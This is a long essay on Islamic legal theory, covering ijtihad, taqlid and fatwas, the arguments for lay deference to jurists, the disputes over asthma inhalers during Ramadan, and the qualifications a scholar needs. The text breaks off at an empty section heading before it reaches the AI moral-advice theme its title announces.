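# Taqlid and Ijtihad: How Islamic Law Governs Lay Deference to Scholars, and What It Suggests for AI Moral Advice

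## What do ijtihad, taqlid and fatwa mean?

Islamic law (the sharia) covers prayer, fasting and diet as well as contracts, marriage and crime. Most people who try to live by it have never studied it, so they ask someone who has. Muslim jurists have spent more than a thousand years working out rules for asking and answering these questions. They have done so mostly within legal theory (usul al-fiqh), which sets out the sources of the law and how to derive rulings from them.

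Ijtihad is a qualified jurist's full effort to reach a ruling from those sources where they leave the answer uncertain. Such a jurist is called a mujtahid. Taqlid is accepting another person's ruling without knowing the proof for it, and someone who does this is a muqallid. A mufti is a scholar who answers legal questions that people bring him, and his answer is a fatwa.

Sunnis, the large majority of Muslims, and Twelver Shi'is, the largest Shi'i community, both use these words, but somewhat differently. Twelvers hold that twelve Imams from the Prophet Muhammad's family inherited his authority to guide the community, and that the twelfth has been in hiding since the ninth century. Believers can no longer get guidance from him directly, so jurists now provide it.

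### The sources, and what they leave uncertain

Sunni jurists usually count four sources of law. The Qur'an comes first and the Sunna second. The Sunna is the Prophet's example, which later Muslims know through hadiths, reports of what he said and did. The third source, consensus, is the agreement of the qualified jurists in a given period on a ruling. The fourth, analogy, extends a known ruling to a new case where the same reason applies.

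The list varies a little. In a chapter translated as *Al-Ghazālī on the Essentials of Interpretative Autonomy (Ijtihād)*, al-Ghazali (d. 1111), a jurist and theologian who wrote a classic work of legal theory, put reason fourth. He used "reason" narrowly, for the presumption that people have no duty until a text, or an analogy drawn from a text, establishes one. He treated analogy as a way of deriving more from the texts. Twelver jurists also count reason as the fourth source, but they exclude almost all forms of analogy, according to Encyclopaedia Iranica's article *EJTEHĀD*, and they accept reports from the Imams as well as those from the Prophet.

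Some rulings rest on proof that jurists regard as decisive. Al-Ghazali's examples are the five daily prayers and the obligatory alms. He wrote that disputing these is a sin and that ijtihad has no place there. Ijtihad applies to rulings that lack a definitive proof, where a scholar who gets the answer wrong commits no sin. The jurist normally reaches a probable judgment (zann), an opinion he considers more likely than the alternatives. Encyclopaedia Iranica takes a definition from the Twelver jurist 'Allama al-Hilli (d. 1325) and describes it as common to Sunni and Shi'i writers. It defines ijtihad as the utmost effort spent on legal questions "admitting of only probable answers".

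The word ijtihad implies serious effort. Al-Ghazali pointed out that an Arabic speaker may use its verb form for someone lifting a millstone but never for someone carrying a mustard seed. On his account, ijtihad is complete only when the jurist feels that he has nothing left to search for.

Most people who know a good deal of law are still muqallids by this standard. Sharif (2007), defending taqlid in *The Truth About Taqlid (Part I)*, counts as muqallids both students who have worked through a school's handbooks and jurists who fall short of ijtihad. He cites the Damascus jurist Ibn Taymiyya (d. 1328), who held that a person who knows one scholar's view and its proof, but not the opposing scholar's, remains a muqallid because he cannot weigh the two.

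### One question, from asker to answer

During Ramadan, the month of fasting, healthy adult Muslims take no food or drink between dawn and sunset. This duty is certain, but it is less clear whether using an asthma inhaler during those hours breaks the fast, because neither the Qur'an nor the hadiths mention inhalers.

*What is fatwa?*, by Egypt's official fatwa body, Dar al-Ifta, describes four stages in a mufti's work on such a question. He first pictures the case by questioning the asker about time, place, person and circumstances until he understands it. He then classifies it under a heading of the law. Third, he derives the ruling from the Qur'an, the Sunna or consensus, or by analogy. Finally, he applies the ruling to the facts. Before issuing the fatwa, he checks that it does not contradict a definitive text, consensus or an established legal maxim, or defeat the purposes of the law.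 If it does, he must revise it.

Dar al-Ifta's answer, *Using asthma inhalers during the fasting hours of Ramadan*, shows traces of these stages. The questioner wrote two short sentences. The office looked into how inhalers work and consulted specialists. It then classed the medicated air with road dust, flour dust, smoke and pollen, which jurists exempt because nobody can avoid them when breathing or separate them from the air. The fast therefore stays valid. The obvious weakness in this analogy is that using an inhaler is deliberate. The office addresses this by treating the medicine as part of what an asthma patient needs in order to breathe at all.

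The asker's only role is to describe the case honestly and then act on the reply. The office quotes no verse or hadith, does not name the jurists who recognised the exemptions, and does not mention that muftis elsewhere have reached the opposite conclusion.

Jordan's General Iftaa Department ruled in *Islamic Ruling on Using an Inhaler while Fasting in Ramadan* (2026) that using an inhaler breaks the fast. It explains in half a sentence that the medicine is meant to reach the lungs, which are part of the body cavity. Most of the answer covers what to do next. Someone who needs the inhaler now and then should use it, keep abstaining for the rest of the day and make up the fast later. Someone who needs it daily should also use it and keep abstaining, but feed a needy person for each missed day instead of making up the fast.

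The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a council of jurists under the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, drew the body's boundary differently. In *Invalidators of Fasting in the Field of Therapeutics* (2018), it ruled that the test is whether a substance passes beyond the throat into the digestive system. It allowed the ordinary inhaler because the medicine is aimed at the airways, and the trace that reaches the stomach is smaller than what a person swallows after rinsing the mouth before prayer or using a tooth-stick. It ruled that humidified treatments (in effect, nebulisers) and dry-powder capsules do break the fast, because more of the substance reaches the stomach.

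Cairo and the academy both allow the ordinary inhaler, but for different reasons, and the difference would matter for a nebuliser. It seems to have as good a claim as an inhaler if the excuse is that the medicine is needed and unavoidable, but it fails if the test is how much reaches the stomach. An asthmatic who has learned only that "inhalers are fine" cannot tell whether a nebuliser is allowed too, and has to ask again.

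Twelver jurists also disagree. The Office of al-Sistani's question-and-answer page *Fasting* gives the ruling of Ali al-Sistani, the senior jurist in Najaf, that the spray does not invalidate the fast if it enters the respiratory tract and not the passage of food and drink. The asker has to determine which passage it enters. The Office of al-Najafy, which speaks for another Twelver jurist, says that a device that turns a liquid into mist definitely breaks the fast, while one that delivers a powder appears not to, provided the person does not taste it. On powder, this is nearly the opposite of the academy's position.

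People who ask for fatwas sometimes find out that muftis disagree. One person wrote to the website About Islam after hearing two opposing fatwas on using an inhaler while fasting and not knowing which to follow. The reply, in *Does Inhaler Break Your Fast?* (2026), was another fatwa, which permitted the inhaler on the ground that it only provides some moisture.

### Advice and judgment

A person can hold several conflicting fatwas at once because a fatwa is non-binding advice. The Cairo jurist al-Qarafi (d. 1285) wrote a treatise on how fatwas differ from other legal acts, now in English as *The Criterion for Distinguishing Legal Opinions from Judicial Rulings*. A judge's ruling is final, while a ruler's administrative act is binding but officials may revise it later. Two heirs who quarrel over a house need a judge, because each could find a mufti to agree with him and the quarrel would go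 on. An asthmatic deciding what to do tomorrow has no opponent, so advice is enough.

"Not binding" here means that no court will enforce the answer. Whether a believer may in good conscience set it aside is a separate question, which jurists discuss at length. Under *Islamic Laws*, the manual from al-Sistani's office for his followers, someone who follows the most learned mujtahid may not replace that mujtahid's fatwa with another jurist's on the same point.

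Egypt's Dar al-Ifta also tells muftis not to assert that a ruling comes from God unless it rests on a definitive text. A mufti can say that God requires the Ramadan fast because that is certain, but whether an inhaler breaks the fast is uncertain, so his answer there is his own best judgment or another scholar's.

Muftis often pass on another jurist's opinion, because a mufti need not be a mujtahid. Islamic Law Blog's *Al-Qarāfī's collection of legal distinctions* (2018) describes how al-Qarafi divided jurists and law students into three levels and discussed which opinions each may issue. The person asking may not know the level of the person who answers.

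### Schools and living jurists

Some of the disagreement over inhalers follows differences between the Sunni schools. A school (madhhab) is a tradition of legal doctrine and method that its members trace to a founding jurist. The four that survive on a large scale are the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, named after jurists of the eighth and ninth centuries. Each has handbooks that generations of students have learned and commented on, and a mufti trained in a school usually starts from them, so to that extent he is a muqallid himself.

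An answer on AskGov, a Singapore government website, attributes the strict view of inhalers to the Shafi'i school and the lenient one to the Hanbalis and some Malikis. Its own advice depends on how often the person needs the inhaler. But a mufti's school does not determine his ruling. In *Use of an Asthma Pump/Inhaler while Fasting*, the late Shafi'i mufti Taha Karaan advised asthmatics who badly wanted to fast to use the inhaler and complete the day. He acknowledged that this was "a non-standard position" but thought the sanctity of fasting during Ramadan itself justified it. He said anyone uneasy about relying on him could also make up the day later, or feed a needy person if they could not.

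Twelver Shi'is have their own legal school, but a layperson's main tie is to a particular jurist. Al-Sistani's manual gives every believer three options: be a mujtahid, follow one, or act cautiously enough to satisfy every credible opinion (for example, by avoiding anything that some mujtahids forbid and others allow). Most people can manage only the second. They follow a marja' al-taqlid, a living senior jurist, and learn his rulings directly from him, through people they trust, or from his printed manual.

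A Sunni with asthma can in practice ask any available mufti or fatwa office whether using an inhaler breaks the fast, while a Twelver looks up the answer of the jurist she already follows. If two Twelvers use the same mist inhaler while fasting in Ramadan, the one who follows al-Sistani is still fasting validly, but the one who follows al-Najafy is not.

### A neutral word and a reproach

The Arabic root of "taqlid" relates to necklaces and collars, and writers disagree about who wears the collar. For Sharif, the follower wears it and lets the scholar lead him by it. But al-Alwani, in *Taqlid and Ijtihad*, also records an older usage in which a sultan "necklaces" an official with a duty, which would put the collar on the jurist. Twelver writers tend to favor this second reading. An introductory guide titled *Taqlid* compares the practice to placing responsibility for one's deeds on the jurist's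 shoulders.

Al-Sistani's manual uses "taqlid" neutrally, to mean undertaking to follow a particular mujtahid's fatwas. It begins when a person forms the intention to follow them, even if he has not yet acted on any. Al-Alwani, a Sunni scholar who chaired the Fiqh Council of North America, uses the word mostly as a criticism. He quotes an early authority who saw no difference between a person who practises taqlid and an animal on a lead, and he concludes that Muslims should generally avoid taqlid.

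Much of this conflict is only apparent. Al-Alwani agrees that someone without training should ask a scholar, and cites the Qur'anic command to ask those who know, the same verse Sharif cites to show that taqlid is lawful. Al-Alwani reports that some scholars call such reliance "following" and reserve "taqlid" for something worse, so whether obeying a mufti counts as taqlid depends partly on the definition.

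The meaning of "ijtihad" has also shifted. Early Twelver jurists condemned ijtihad. Al-Tusi (d. 1067) accepted merely probable reports as a basis for law, but he denied practising ijtihad because he took the word to mean the kind of loose reasoning he associated with analogy. By al-Hilli's time, leading Twelvers were using the word for their own work.

Even with these terms defined, al-Alwani and Sharif disagree about whether a layperson must ask for the proof behind a fatwa. Al-Alwani writes that most scholars require the questioner to ask for it and the mufti to supply it. Sharif calls that demand an innovation that scholars have consistently warned against, relying on al-Khatib al-Baghdadi (d. 1071), who thought a layperson could not truly understand a proof without years of study. They cannot both be right about what most jurists held. If an asthmatic receives only a yes or no, al-Alwani's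 account implies that she should write back and ask why, while Sharif's allows her to act on the answer because she could not judge the reasons anyway.

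## Why may a layperson follow a jurist at all, and on which questions?

In the Qur'an, God condemns people who defend their religion by saying that they found their fathers following it (43:23), and forbids people to say about him what they do not know. Opponents of taqlid quoted both passages, because a layperson who acts on a fatwa without knowing its proof seems to fall under them. Jurists who allowed taqlid had to explain why the passages did not apply to it. Al-Amidi (d. 1233), a Sunni theologian and legal theorist, gave three arguments, and other jurists used much the same ones.

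### Three arguments for following

The first is the verse "ask the people of remembrance if you do not know" (16:43 and 21:7). Jurists take the people of remembrance to be those who have knowledge. In both places the sentence comes straight after a statement that the messengers God sent before Muhammad were also men, so one could object that it concerns sacred history rather than law. Al-Amidi argued from the general wording that the command addresses everyone and covers whatever a person does not know, since nothing in it limits it to one subject. At the very least, he thought, it permits asking, which was enough to answer his opponents, who held that following a mufti was forbidden.

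Even on this reading, the verse supports less than he needed, because God tells people to ask but does not say they may act on the answer without hearing the reasons. Al-Alwani also accepts the verse, but in *The Scope of Taqlid* he describes asking for a fatwa as asking for a learned opinion together with its proof.

The second argument rests on the practice of the Companions, the Muslims who had known the Prophet. Darul Tahqiq's *Laymen asking Scholars for Proof*, a polemical web page that loosely translates classical passages, includes al-Ghazali and the Hanbali jurist Ibn Qudama (d. 1223), who both wrote that the Companions gave rulings to ordinary people and never told them to reach the level of ijtihad. Al-Amidi added that scholars in that period answered promptly, without mentioning their proof, and that nobody objected. He treated this as a consensus and dated it to before the dissenters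 appeared, so that their disagreement could not undo it.

This is good evidence that a layperson need not study law before acting, but it is weaker evidence on whether she should hear a reason. A Companion's proof was often something he had heard the Prophet say, which he could repeat in a sentence if asked. Al-Alwani writes that the early scholars did explain their evidence when questioned, and al-Amidi's description does not rule that out.

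Al-Amidi's third argument begins with a layperson who faces a new legal question. Both sides agreed that he has some obligation. He can find out what it is by examining the evidence himself or by following someone who has. If everyone had to examine the evidence, people would abandon their trades and crafts, the fields would go untilled and the world would fall into ruin. Al-Amidi held that God has excluded hardship of this kind, citing the verse "He has not laid upon you any hardship in religion" (22:78) and the Prophet's saying that there is to be no harm in Islam. Al-Ghazali and Ibn Qudama made the same point about work and trade.

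Unlike the other two, this argument does not depend on interpreting a verse or the silence of early Muslims. But it assumes that the only alternative to following a jurist is becoming one, and some opponents denied that.

### Must she know the reason?

These opponents belonged to the Mu'tazila, a theological school that gave human reason a large role in religion. According to al-Khatib al-Baghdadi, in a passage that Darul Tahqiq translates, some of them held that a layperson should ask the scholar to explain the reason for a fatwa and may act on it only once he understands. Al-Amidi attributed a stricter version to some of the Mu'tazila of Baghdad, in which the layperson had to see from the proof that the mufti's ijtihad was sound.

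The argument about livelihoods has little force against the milder version of the demand, because listening to an explanation takes a few minutes. Any asthmatic can follow Cairo's comparison of the inhaler with dust and smoke. Al-Khatib answered this demand by insisting on years of study, because he thought a person must grasp the intricacies of legal analogy to understand a ruling.

The inhaler example at least partly supports him. Jordan's appeal to the body cavity, which led to the opposite ruling, is just as easy to follow. But to judge which explanation is better, the asthmatic would need to know how jurists define that cavity and how far the exemption for dust extends.

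Quoting a verse or hadith to a layperson raises a similar difficulty. *Introduction to the Study of Juristic Schools and Doctrines* (1998) cites the author of a poem on legal theory who barred anyone not qualified for ijtihad from acting on the meaning of either, even if it was reliably transmitted, because another text may have abrogated or restricted it without the layperson knowing. Later critics, such as the hadith scholar al-Albani, replied that many ordinary people can understand plain evidence when someone shows it to them.

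So the stricter demand does require everyone to become a jurist, and the argument about livelihoods counts against it. The milder demand is feasible, and knowing the reason for a ruling on inhalers does help an asthmatic judge whether it covers her nebuliser. That makes asking for the reason useful, but it is hard to see why the validity of her fast should depend on whether she asked.

Al-Alwani is not quite consistent on whether a layperson must ask for proof. He had earlier reported that a majority required it, but in *The Scope of Taqlid* he only recommends that she ask the jurist how he reached his ruling and weigh the evidence, though he adds that the jurist may not refuse to tell her. He cites two classical works for the majority view, one of them al-Amidi's. But al-Amidi held that the layperson must follow the mufti, attributed this position to the most exacting legal theorists, and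 named only some Baghdad Mu'tazila as requiring proof. At least by al-Amidi's account, Sharif was right to treat the requirement as a minority view.

### A proof for following, none for the ruling

Al-Ghazali defined taqlid, as Sharif quotes him, as "accepting the view of someone without a proof". He held in *al-Mustasfa*, his main work on legal theory, that taqlid is never a source of knowledge, but he also held that a layperson who follows a mufti acts on proof. The two claims are consistent because the layperson has proof that they should follow the mufti, not proof that the mufti's ruling is correct.

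Suppose a qualified mufti tells an asthmatic that her inhaler does not break the fast. She has no proof that his answer is correct. But if the arguments above succeed, she has proof that a person who cannot perform ijtihad must act on a qualified mufti's answer. Since he is qualified and this is his answer, she has proof that she must act on it. She can justify following him without knowing the medical or legal reasons for his answer.

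Al-Amidi compared a layperson who follows a mufti to a judge who rules on the word of upright witnesses. The judge did not see the debtor take the money, but he has grounds to rule for the creditor because the law obliges him to accept such testimony. Al-Amidi defined taqlid as acting on another person's word without a binding proof, so neither the judge nor the layperson was practising it. His examples of real taqlid were a layperson who follows another layperson and a mujtahid who follows his equal. He did not object to calling obedience to a mufti taqlid if that was the customary usage.

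Al-Juwayni (d. 1085), who taught al-Ghazali, included the same idea in his definition of taqlid. According to IslamOnline's *al-Taqlid wa-Fatwa Ighlaq Bab al-Ijtihad*, he defined it as following someone when no proof supports following him.

Like the layperson, the jurist can be sure what to do while unsure about the ruling itself. In *al-Mahsul fi 'Ilm Usul al-Fiqh*, al-Razi addressed how law can count as knowledge when it consists largely of probable judgments. He replied that once a mujtahid thinks it likely that a new case shares the basis of a known ruling, the mujtahid is certain that he must act on that judgment. Unlike the layperson, however, he has evidence about the ruling.

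The layperson's permission to follow a jurist is also conditional. In a classical passage translated in The Humble I's *Taqlid & Madhhabs* (2018), she follows a guide only because he has the necessary knowledge. If she even suspects that he lacks it, she may no longer follow him, just as a sick man should not put himself in the hands of someone he knows is no doctor. She can therefore lose her justification for following him without learning anything new about the law.

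Al-Amidi considered the objection that muftis make mistakes and sometimes lie, so God would be commanding laypeople to follow falsehood. He answered that a layperson who reasoned for himself would be even more likely to go wrong. Elsewhere, when others argued that the Prophet could not err in ijtihad because God commands people to obey the Prophet's judgments, al-Amidi replied that God also commands laypeople to follow muftis, who can err.

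The reply works if muftis are more reliable than laypeople, which seems likely on most legal questions. But it does not help a layperson who has heard two muftis disagree. The proof that she may follow a qualified scholar supports following the Cairo ruling as much as the Amman one, and gives her no reason to think either is more likely to be correct.

One can also ask how a layperson knows the general rule. Al-Amidi established it by interpreting a command, identifying a consensus and working through a dilemma, all of which belongs to legal theory. If she accepts the rule because a mufti told her to, she is relying on his authority to prove his authority. Ibn Qudama, in the passage that Darul Tahqiq gives, wrote that Muslims know the Companions' practice as a matter of necessity, through reports that scholars and laypeople passed down in great numbers. A layperson could then know without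 study that people like her have always asked scholars and acted on their answers. This seems enough to support the bare permission to follow a scholar, but it is less convincing for finer points that scholars themselves dispute, such as whether she may follow an answer without hearing the explanation.

### Belief in God

These arguments for taqlid rest on the Qur'an and the practice of the early Muslims, so they can justify deference only for someone who has grounds for believing in Islam. If she believed in God and the Prophet merely because a scholar told her to, her deference would have no basis. Al-Amidi and most other theologians barred taqlid in the foundations of belief, such as God's existence and attributes, though for other reasons.

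Al-Amidi argued that people have a duty to know God and that taqlid cannot produce knowledge, because the person being followed can be wrong. One person may follow a teacher who says the world had a beginning, while another follows a teacher who says it is eternal. If taqlid produced knowledge, both beliefs would have to be true, which is impossible. He also thought that people have a duty to reflect on God's creation, which they neglect by adopting someone else's conclusion.

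He named three dissenting parties: al-'Anbari, an eighth-century judge in Basra; the Hashwiyya, a scornful name for certain literalist traditionalists; and the Ta'limiyya, Shi'is who held that truth comes only through the teaching of an infallible Imam. Some dissenters went further and said that taqlid in belief was obligatory and reasoning about it forbidden.

The dissenters had a serious historical argument. The Prophet and his Companions accepted ordinary people as Muslims without examining their theology, although most of those people had no training in it. The dissenters also argued that proofs about God are harder than proofs about law, so if laypeople may defer on law, they should be allowed to defer on theology too.

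Al-Amidi replied to the first point that those ordinary believers did have the required knowledge, because they knew the proof in outline even if they could not set it out in detail. He replied to the second that belief requires certainty, while law requires only probable judgment, which following a mufti can supply. The argument from livelihoods does not extend to belief either, because the questions of belief on which he barred taqlid are few, while new legal cases keep arising. This difference in number is real, but his claim that early converts knew the proofs in outline is harder to accept. He inferred it from the fact that nobody rebuked them, and the dissenters explained the same fact by saying that no proof was needed.

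Al-Ghazali was more lenient with ordinary believers. Alhayyani (2024), in *Al-Ghazali on Taqlid, Ijtihad, and Forming Beliefs*, quotes the historian Frank Griffel, who finds that al-Ghazali welcomed taqlid among them because independent thought might lead them into unbelief. Scholars, however, had a religious duty to reason for themselves. In Alhayyani's reading of the autobiography *The Deliverance from Error*, al-Ghazali asks even a humble believer to understand a basic argument for God's existence.

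In the same book, al-Ghazali recalled noticing in his youth that the children of Christians, Jews and Muslims grew up in their parents' religion. That was when he lost his attachment to inherited belief. Alhayyani calls this problem epistemic luck, since a person who believes on authority is right only if the authorities around her happen to be right. He also finds it elitist to tell most people that they cannot work out anything important for themselves.

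This luck also matters for following the law. If a believer holds Islam by taqlid, her proof that she should follow muftis depends on the accident of where she was born. Al-Ghazali's leniency therefore leaves the people who most need a mufti with the weakest justification for following one. Al-Amidi avoids this problem only by crediting them with proofs that many of them could not state.

### Duties that every Muslim knows

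Al-Alwani extends the ban on taqlid from belief to the basic rules of practice, such as the prohibitions of wine and usury. He reasons that taqlid is an allowance for people without access to the relevant texts, and that the texts on these rules are available and clear to every Muslim. But a layperson may follow a jurist on what exactly makes a transaction usurious, because that is open to interpretation.

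According to al-Amidi, the Mu'tazili theologian al-Jubba'i also drew a line within the law, letting laypeople follow a jurist on questions open to ijtihad but not on others, such as the five acts of worship. This partly accepted the Baghdad Mu'tazila's demand for proof, limiting it to questions where jurists regard the proof as decisive. Al-Amidi rejected the division, saying that the arguments for following a jurist apply to both kinds of legal question. He may have had the better case on rulings that are certain but not widely known, since a shopkeeper has no more time to study those than the disputed ones.

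### One jurist following another

A mujtahid has the training that a layperson lacks, so he does not have the layperson's excuse for following someone else. Al-Amidi reported no disagreement that a mujtahid who has examined a question and reached a ruling may not follow someone else against his own conclusion. Jurists did disagree about whether a mujtahid who has not yet examined the question may follow a colleague. Abd al-Hakim Malek, in *Taqlid al-Mujtahid li-Ghayrihi*, finds that most legal theorists forbid it. Malek applies the rule to premises too, so a mujtahid should not borrow another's principles for deciding whether a text is authentic or what it means.

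Al-Muzani (d. 878), a student of al-Shafi'i, the founder of the Shafi'i school, wrote an imaginary cross-examination, reproduced by al-Alwani, of someone who passes judgment by taqlid. The questioner first asks whether the man has a proof for his judgment. If he does, he is not practising taqlid. If he doesn't, the questioner asks what entitles him to shed blood and dispose of property. The man answers that his teacher was a great scholar who never ruled without evidence. The questioner responds that he should then prefer his teacher's teacher, and so on back to the Prophet and the Companions. If the man replies that his teacher had added his predecessors' learning to his own, the same is true of the teacher's students, and since he is one of them, he ought to follow himself.

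The first step is consistent with al-Ghazali's view, since following someone because of a proof is not taqlid in the bad sense. The rest is a problem for a scholar who claims that his teacher's rank makes the ruling correct, but much less of one for the asthmatic, who makes no such claim and is deciding only about her own fast.

Several jurists made exceptions that let a mujtahid follow another scholar. Al-Alwani reports that Muhammad ibn al-Hasan, a student of Abu Hanifa, let a less learned scholar follow a more learned one, and that others permitted following only the Companions. Ibn Taymiyya allowed taqlid when the evidence conflicts, when there is none, or when time is short, and compared such a scholar to a person who can find no water to wash with before prayer. Malek similarly allows exceptions for perplexity and lack of time. The Shafi'i jurist Ibn Surayj was stricter. He let a student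 follow his teacher only on a matter of immediate concern to the student himself, and only if the chance to act would pass before the student could finish his own ijtihad.

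## What must a scholar know to be followed, and can he qualify in only part of the law?

A layperson may follow a scholar only because he has knowledge she lacks, so jurists had to say how much knowledge is enough. Al-Ghazali gave one of the most influential answers. Hallaq (1984), in *Was the Gate of Ijtihad Closed?*, compared Sunni works on legal theory from the eleventh century onwards and found that the later ones depart little from his answer.

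### Al-Ghazali's eight disciplines

Al-Ghazali required a scholar to know eight disciplines. Four are the sources of law, which he counted as the Qur'an, the Sunna, consensus and reason. The other four are the rules of evidence, Arabic, abrogation (the cancelling of an earlier text by a later one) and the transmission of hadiths. For most of them, he also explained how little knowledge would be enough.

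The mujtahid must know the roughly 500 Qur'anic verses with legal content, but he need not memorise them if he knows where to find them. According to a translator's note, two other jurists counted 150 and 364 such verses, and some scholars attribute the differences to method, since certain jurists derive legal rulings from verses that seem to be about belief.

Thousands of hadiths have legal content, but here too the scholar may rely on a book, provided he owns a corrected collection and knows what each chapter covers. Hallaq reports that al-Ghazali had the collections of Abu Dawud or al-Bayhaqi in mind, and that some later theorists lowered the number of hadiths required to 1,200. *Fatwa Making in the Ibadi School* (Mosbah, 2025) finds the same leniency among the Ibadis, a Muslim community separate from Sunnis and Shi'is. The Ibadi jurist al-Salimi argued that many Companions gave fatwas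 although they had memorised only parts of the Qur'an and the hadiths.

Al-Ghazali required the mujtahid to know, before giving a fatwa, either that some earlier scholar held the same view or that the case is new. The mujtahid did not need a list of everything jurists had agreed on. A jurist ruling on inhalers easily meets this requirement, because no earlier consensus could have covered them. In a new case, the mujtahid starts from reason, in al-Ghazali's narrow sense of a presumption that there is no duty.

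A scholar uses the rules of evidence to determine what counts as proof. Some scholars thought he should also know the proofs for God's existence and the Prophet's truthfulness, but al-Ghazali thought firm faith was enough, since the Companions had never studied dialectical theology. He said that a person who believed in the Prophet purely by taqlid could perform ijtihad in law, though he expected anyone who had studied the Qur'an closely enough to do so to have picked up the proofs.

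The mujtahid must know enough Arabic to tell literal from figurative language and general statements from specific ones, but he need not match the great grammarians. For abrogation, he only has to check that the verse or hadith he is using is still in force.

Al-Ghazali made his largest concession on hadith transmission. A hadith reaches later readers through a chain of narrators, and its authority depends on whether each of them was trustworthy. Nobody can investigate the character of people who died centuries ago, and the chains grow longer with every generation. He therefore allowed the mujtahid to accept the hadiths that al-Bukhari and Muslim had included in their collections, and openly called this taqlid. The mujtahid first had to satisfy himself that the expert's standards for judging narrators were sound, but could then trust the expert to have applied them. This comes close to Malek's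 rule that a mujtahid may not borrow another scholar's principles for authenticating texts.

Hallaq uses lists like this one to argue against modern scholars who thought the requirements for ijtihad were impossibly high. He is persuasive about memory, since a good library can make up for most of what a jurist forgets. The difficulty of the other requirements is harder to judge, because a jurist who can look up the text of a verse still has to recognise that it bears on his case.

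Al-Ghazali left out one thing that a modern reader might expect, the detailed rulings that earlier jurists had already worked out. Mujtahids produced those rulings, he argued, so knowing them cannot be a condition for becoming a mujtahid. He did concede that in his own day people acquired the skill by studying them. (Hallaq's summary has him require the substance of such works, which goes further than the translated passage does.)

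The Damascus jurist Ibn al-Salah (d. 1245) agreed about the mujtahid but asked more of the mufti. Al-Nawawi (d. 1277) reports his views in a chapter translated as *The Etiquettes of a Fatwā* (2019). To fulfil the community's collective duty to provide people who can answer legal questions, a mufti must know most of the detailed law from memory and be able to find the rest easily. On the preferred view, he also needs enough arithmetic to work out inheritance shares. Al-Nawawi added that a mufti should not rule on oaths and similar declarations unless he knows how people in the speaker's locality use the words.

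### Al-Shatibi and the purposes of the law

Al-Shatibi (d. 1388), a jurist in Granada, considered many of the usual conditions misplaced or unnecessary, as Abderrazzaq (2018) explains in *The Role of Maqāṣid in Ijtihād*. For him, the first qualification was to understand the purposes of the law (the benefits it is meant to secure and the harms it is meant to prevent) and how they apply to the situation at hand. He held that scholars go wrong most often by neglecting these purposes.

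Al-Shatibi therefore made the Arabic requirement depend on the task. A jurist interpreting a text needs expert knowledge of the language. A jurist weighing benefit against harm needs to know the law's purposes, but can do without expert Arabic when the wording is not at issue or other scholars have already settled it. Al-Shatibi also required the mujtahid to think through an action's consequences before ruling on it, which he felt many muftis of his time failed to do.

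Al-Shatibi applied this method in his fatwa on taxation. The law did not ordinarily allow rulers to tax Muslims beyond the obligatory alms. He permitted a further tax if the treasury could not otherwise meet the people's needs, because leaving those needs unmet would cause harm. His teacher, Ibn Lubb, publicly opposed him. Another Andalusian jurist, Ibn Manzur, accepted the fatwa but added conditions: the need must be genuine, only people who can afford the tax may be charged, and the treasury must spend the money justly and keep checking whether it still needs the tax.

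Abderrazzaq concludes that al-Shatibi made it easier to become a mujtahid. Al-Shatibi's list of requirements is shorter, but he wanted the jurist to grasp God's aim in every area of the law, which is not obviously easier than finding one's way around 500 verses. It is also harder to verify. Other scholars can test whether a man knows which verses have been abrogated, but it is easy to claim to understand the law's purposes, and Ibn Manzur's conditions suggest that a ruler short of money might welcome such a claim.

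### What Twelver jurists add and drop

According to Encyclopaedia Iranica, a Twelver mujtahid must know at least Arabic, the legal contents of the Qur'an and the traditions, and legal theory. These requirements resemble those of al-Ghazali, who said that hadith, language and legal theory made up most of his eight disciplines. The differences come from what Twelvers accept as a source.

Twelvers reject nearly all forms of analogy, so their mujtahid has little use for a skill that some Sunni theorists considered central. Abu al-Husayn al-Basri (d. 1044), whose list of qualifications is the earliest that Hallaq discusses, treated analogy as indispensable. Consensus also matters less to Twelvers. According to WikiShia's *Ijtihad*, they regard it only as evidence of what the Prophet and the Imams taught, not as a source in its own right. A Twelver jurist who finds that earlier scholars agreed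 must therefore still decide whether their agreement reveals an Imam's teaching.

Evaluating transmitters matters more, because much of Twelver law rests on reports passed down by too few people to be certain. By the late thirteenth century Twelver jurists sorted such reports into four classes, a scheme that Encyclopaedia Iranica says is attributed to Jamal al-Din ibn Tawus (d. 1274). Even jurists who normally accept only specified kinds of probable evidence may relax that restriction when judging a transmitter, since the sources give no specific guidance on how to judge one. They face much the same difficulty al-Ghazali did with narrators who were long dead.

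Reason has a larger role here than al-Ghazali gave it. One group of Twelver jurists, following al-Bihbahani (d. 1792), uses it to justify ijtihad itself. They argue that with the twelfth Imam in hiding, jurists can no longer be certain about most of the law, and that the legal system would break down if they refused to act without certainty. On one version of the argument, reason therefore requires them to rely on probability. Most mujtahids since have preferred to base the permission to do so on particular kinds of evidence, which they believe are validated by the Qur'an, the traditions or the everyday practice of rational people.

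The Twelver list also includes an innate, God-given aptitude for legal reasoning, which study cannot provide. Al-Ghazali's eight disciplines include nothing similar, but al-Nawawi required every mufti to be "a jurist of the self", a phrase usually taken to mean someone with a natural feel for the law.

### Why a sinner may follow his own reasoning

Al-Ghazali held that other people may accept a mujtahid's fatwa only if he has probity as well as knowledge. Probity means avoiding the sins that damage a person's moral standing. A sinner's ijtihad can still be sound, and he may act on it himself.

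Suppose a learned jurist with asthma is known to cheat his customers. He studies whether using his inhaler breaks the fast and concludes that it does not. Al-Nawawi wrote that such a jurist must follow his own reasoning on questions in his own life, and reported general agreement that he may not give fatwas. So the jurist uses his inhaler and counts the day as a valid fast, but his asthmatic neighbour may not rely on his conclusion, even if his reasoning is correct.

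A scholar must be honest for a layperson to follow him, because she cannot check his argument. She has only his word that he looked for the evidence honestly and is reporting what he found. Al-Amidi's comparison of a follower to a judge who relies on upright witnesses supports the same requirement, since a judge may not rely on a witness he knows to be a liar.

Ibn al-Salah thought that a mufti was more like a hadith transmitter than a witness. Kinship or enmity can disqualify a witness because he speaks for or against a particular person. A mufti reports what the law is for everyone, so family ties don't disqualify him, and al-Nawawi also accepted muftis who were slaves, who were blind, or who could not speak but could write or gesture intelligibly. Al-Mawardi made an exception for a mufti whose fatwa shows hostility towards a particular person. Such a mufti has become that person's opponent,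 so his fatwa no longer counts against that person.

Jurists also disagreed about scholars who behave well in public but whose private lives nobody has examined. Some rejected their fatwas, as they would reject their testimony. Al-Nawawi preferred to accept them, because ordinary people cannot investigate private conduct as judges do. His view makes the requirement of probity fairly weak in practice, since it excludes known sinners but not scholars who hide their sins well.

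### The ranks of jurists

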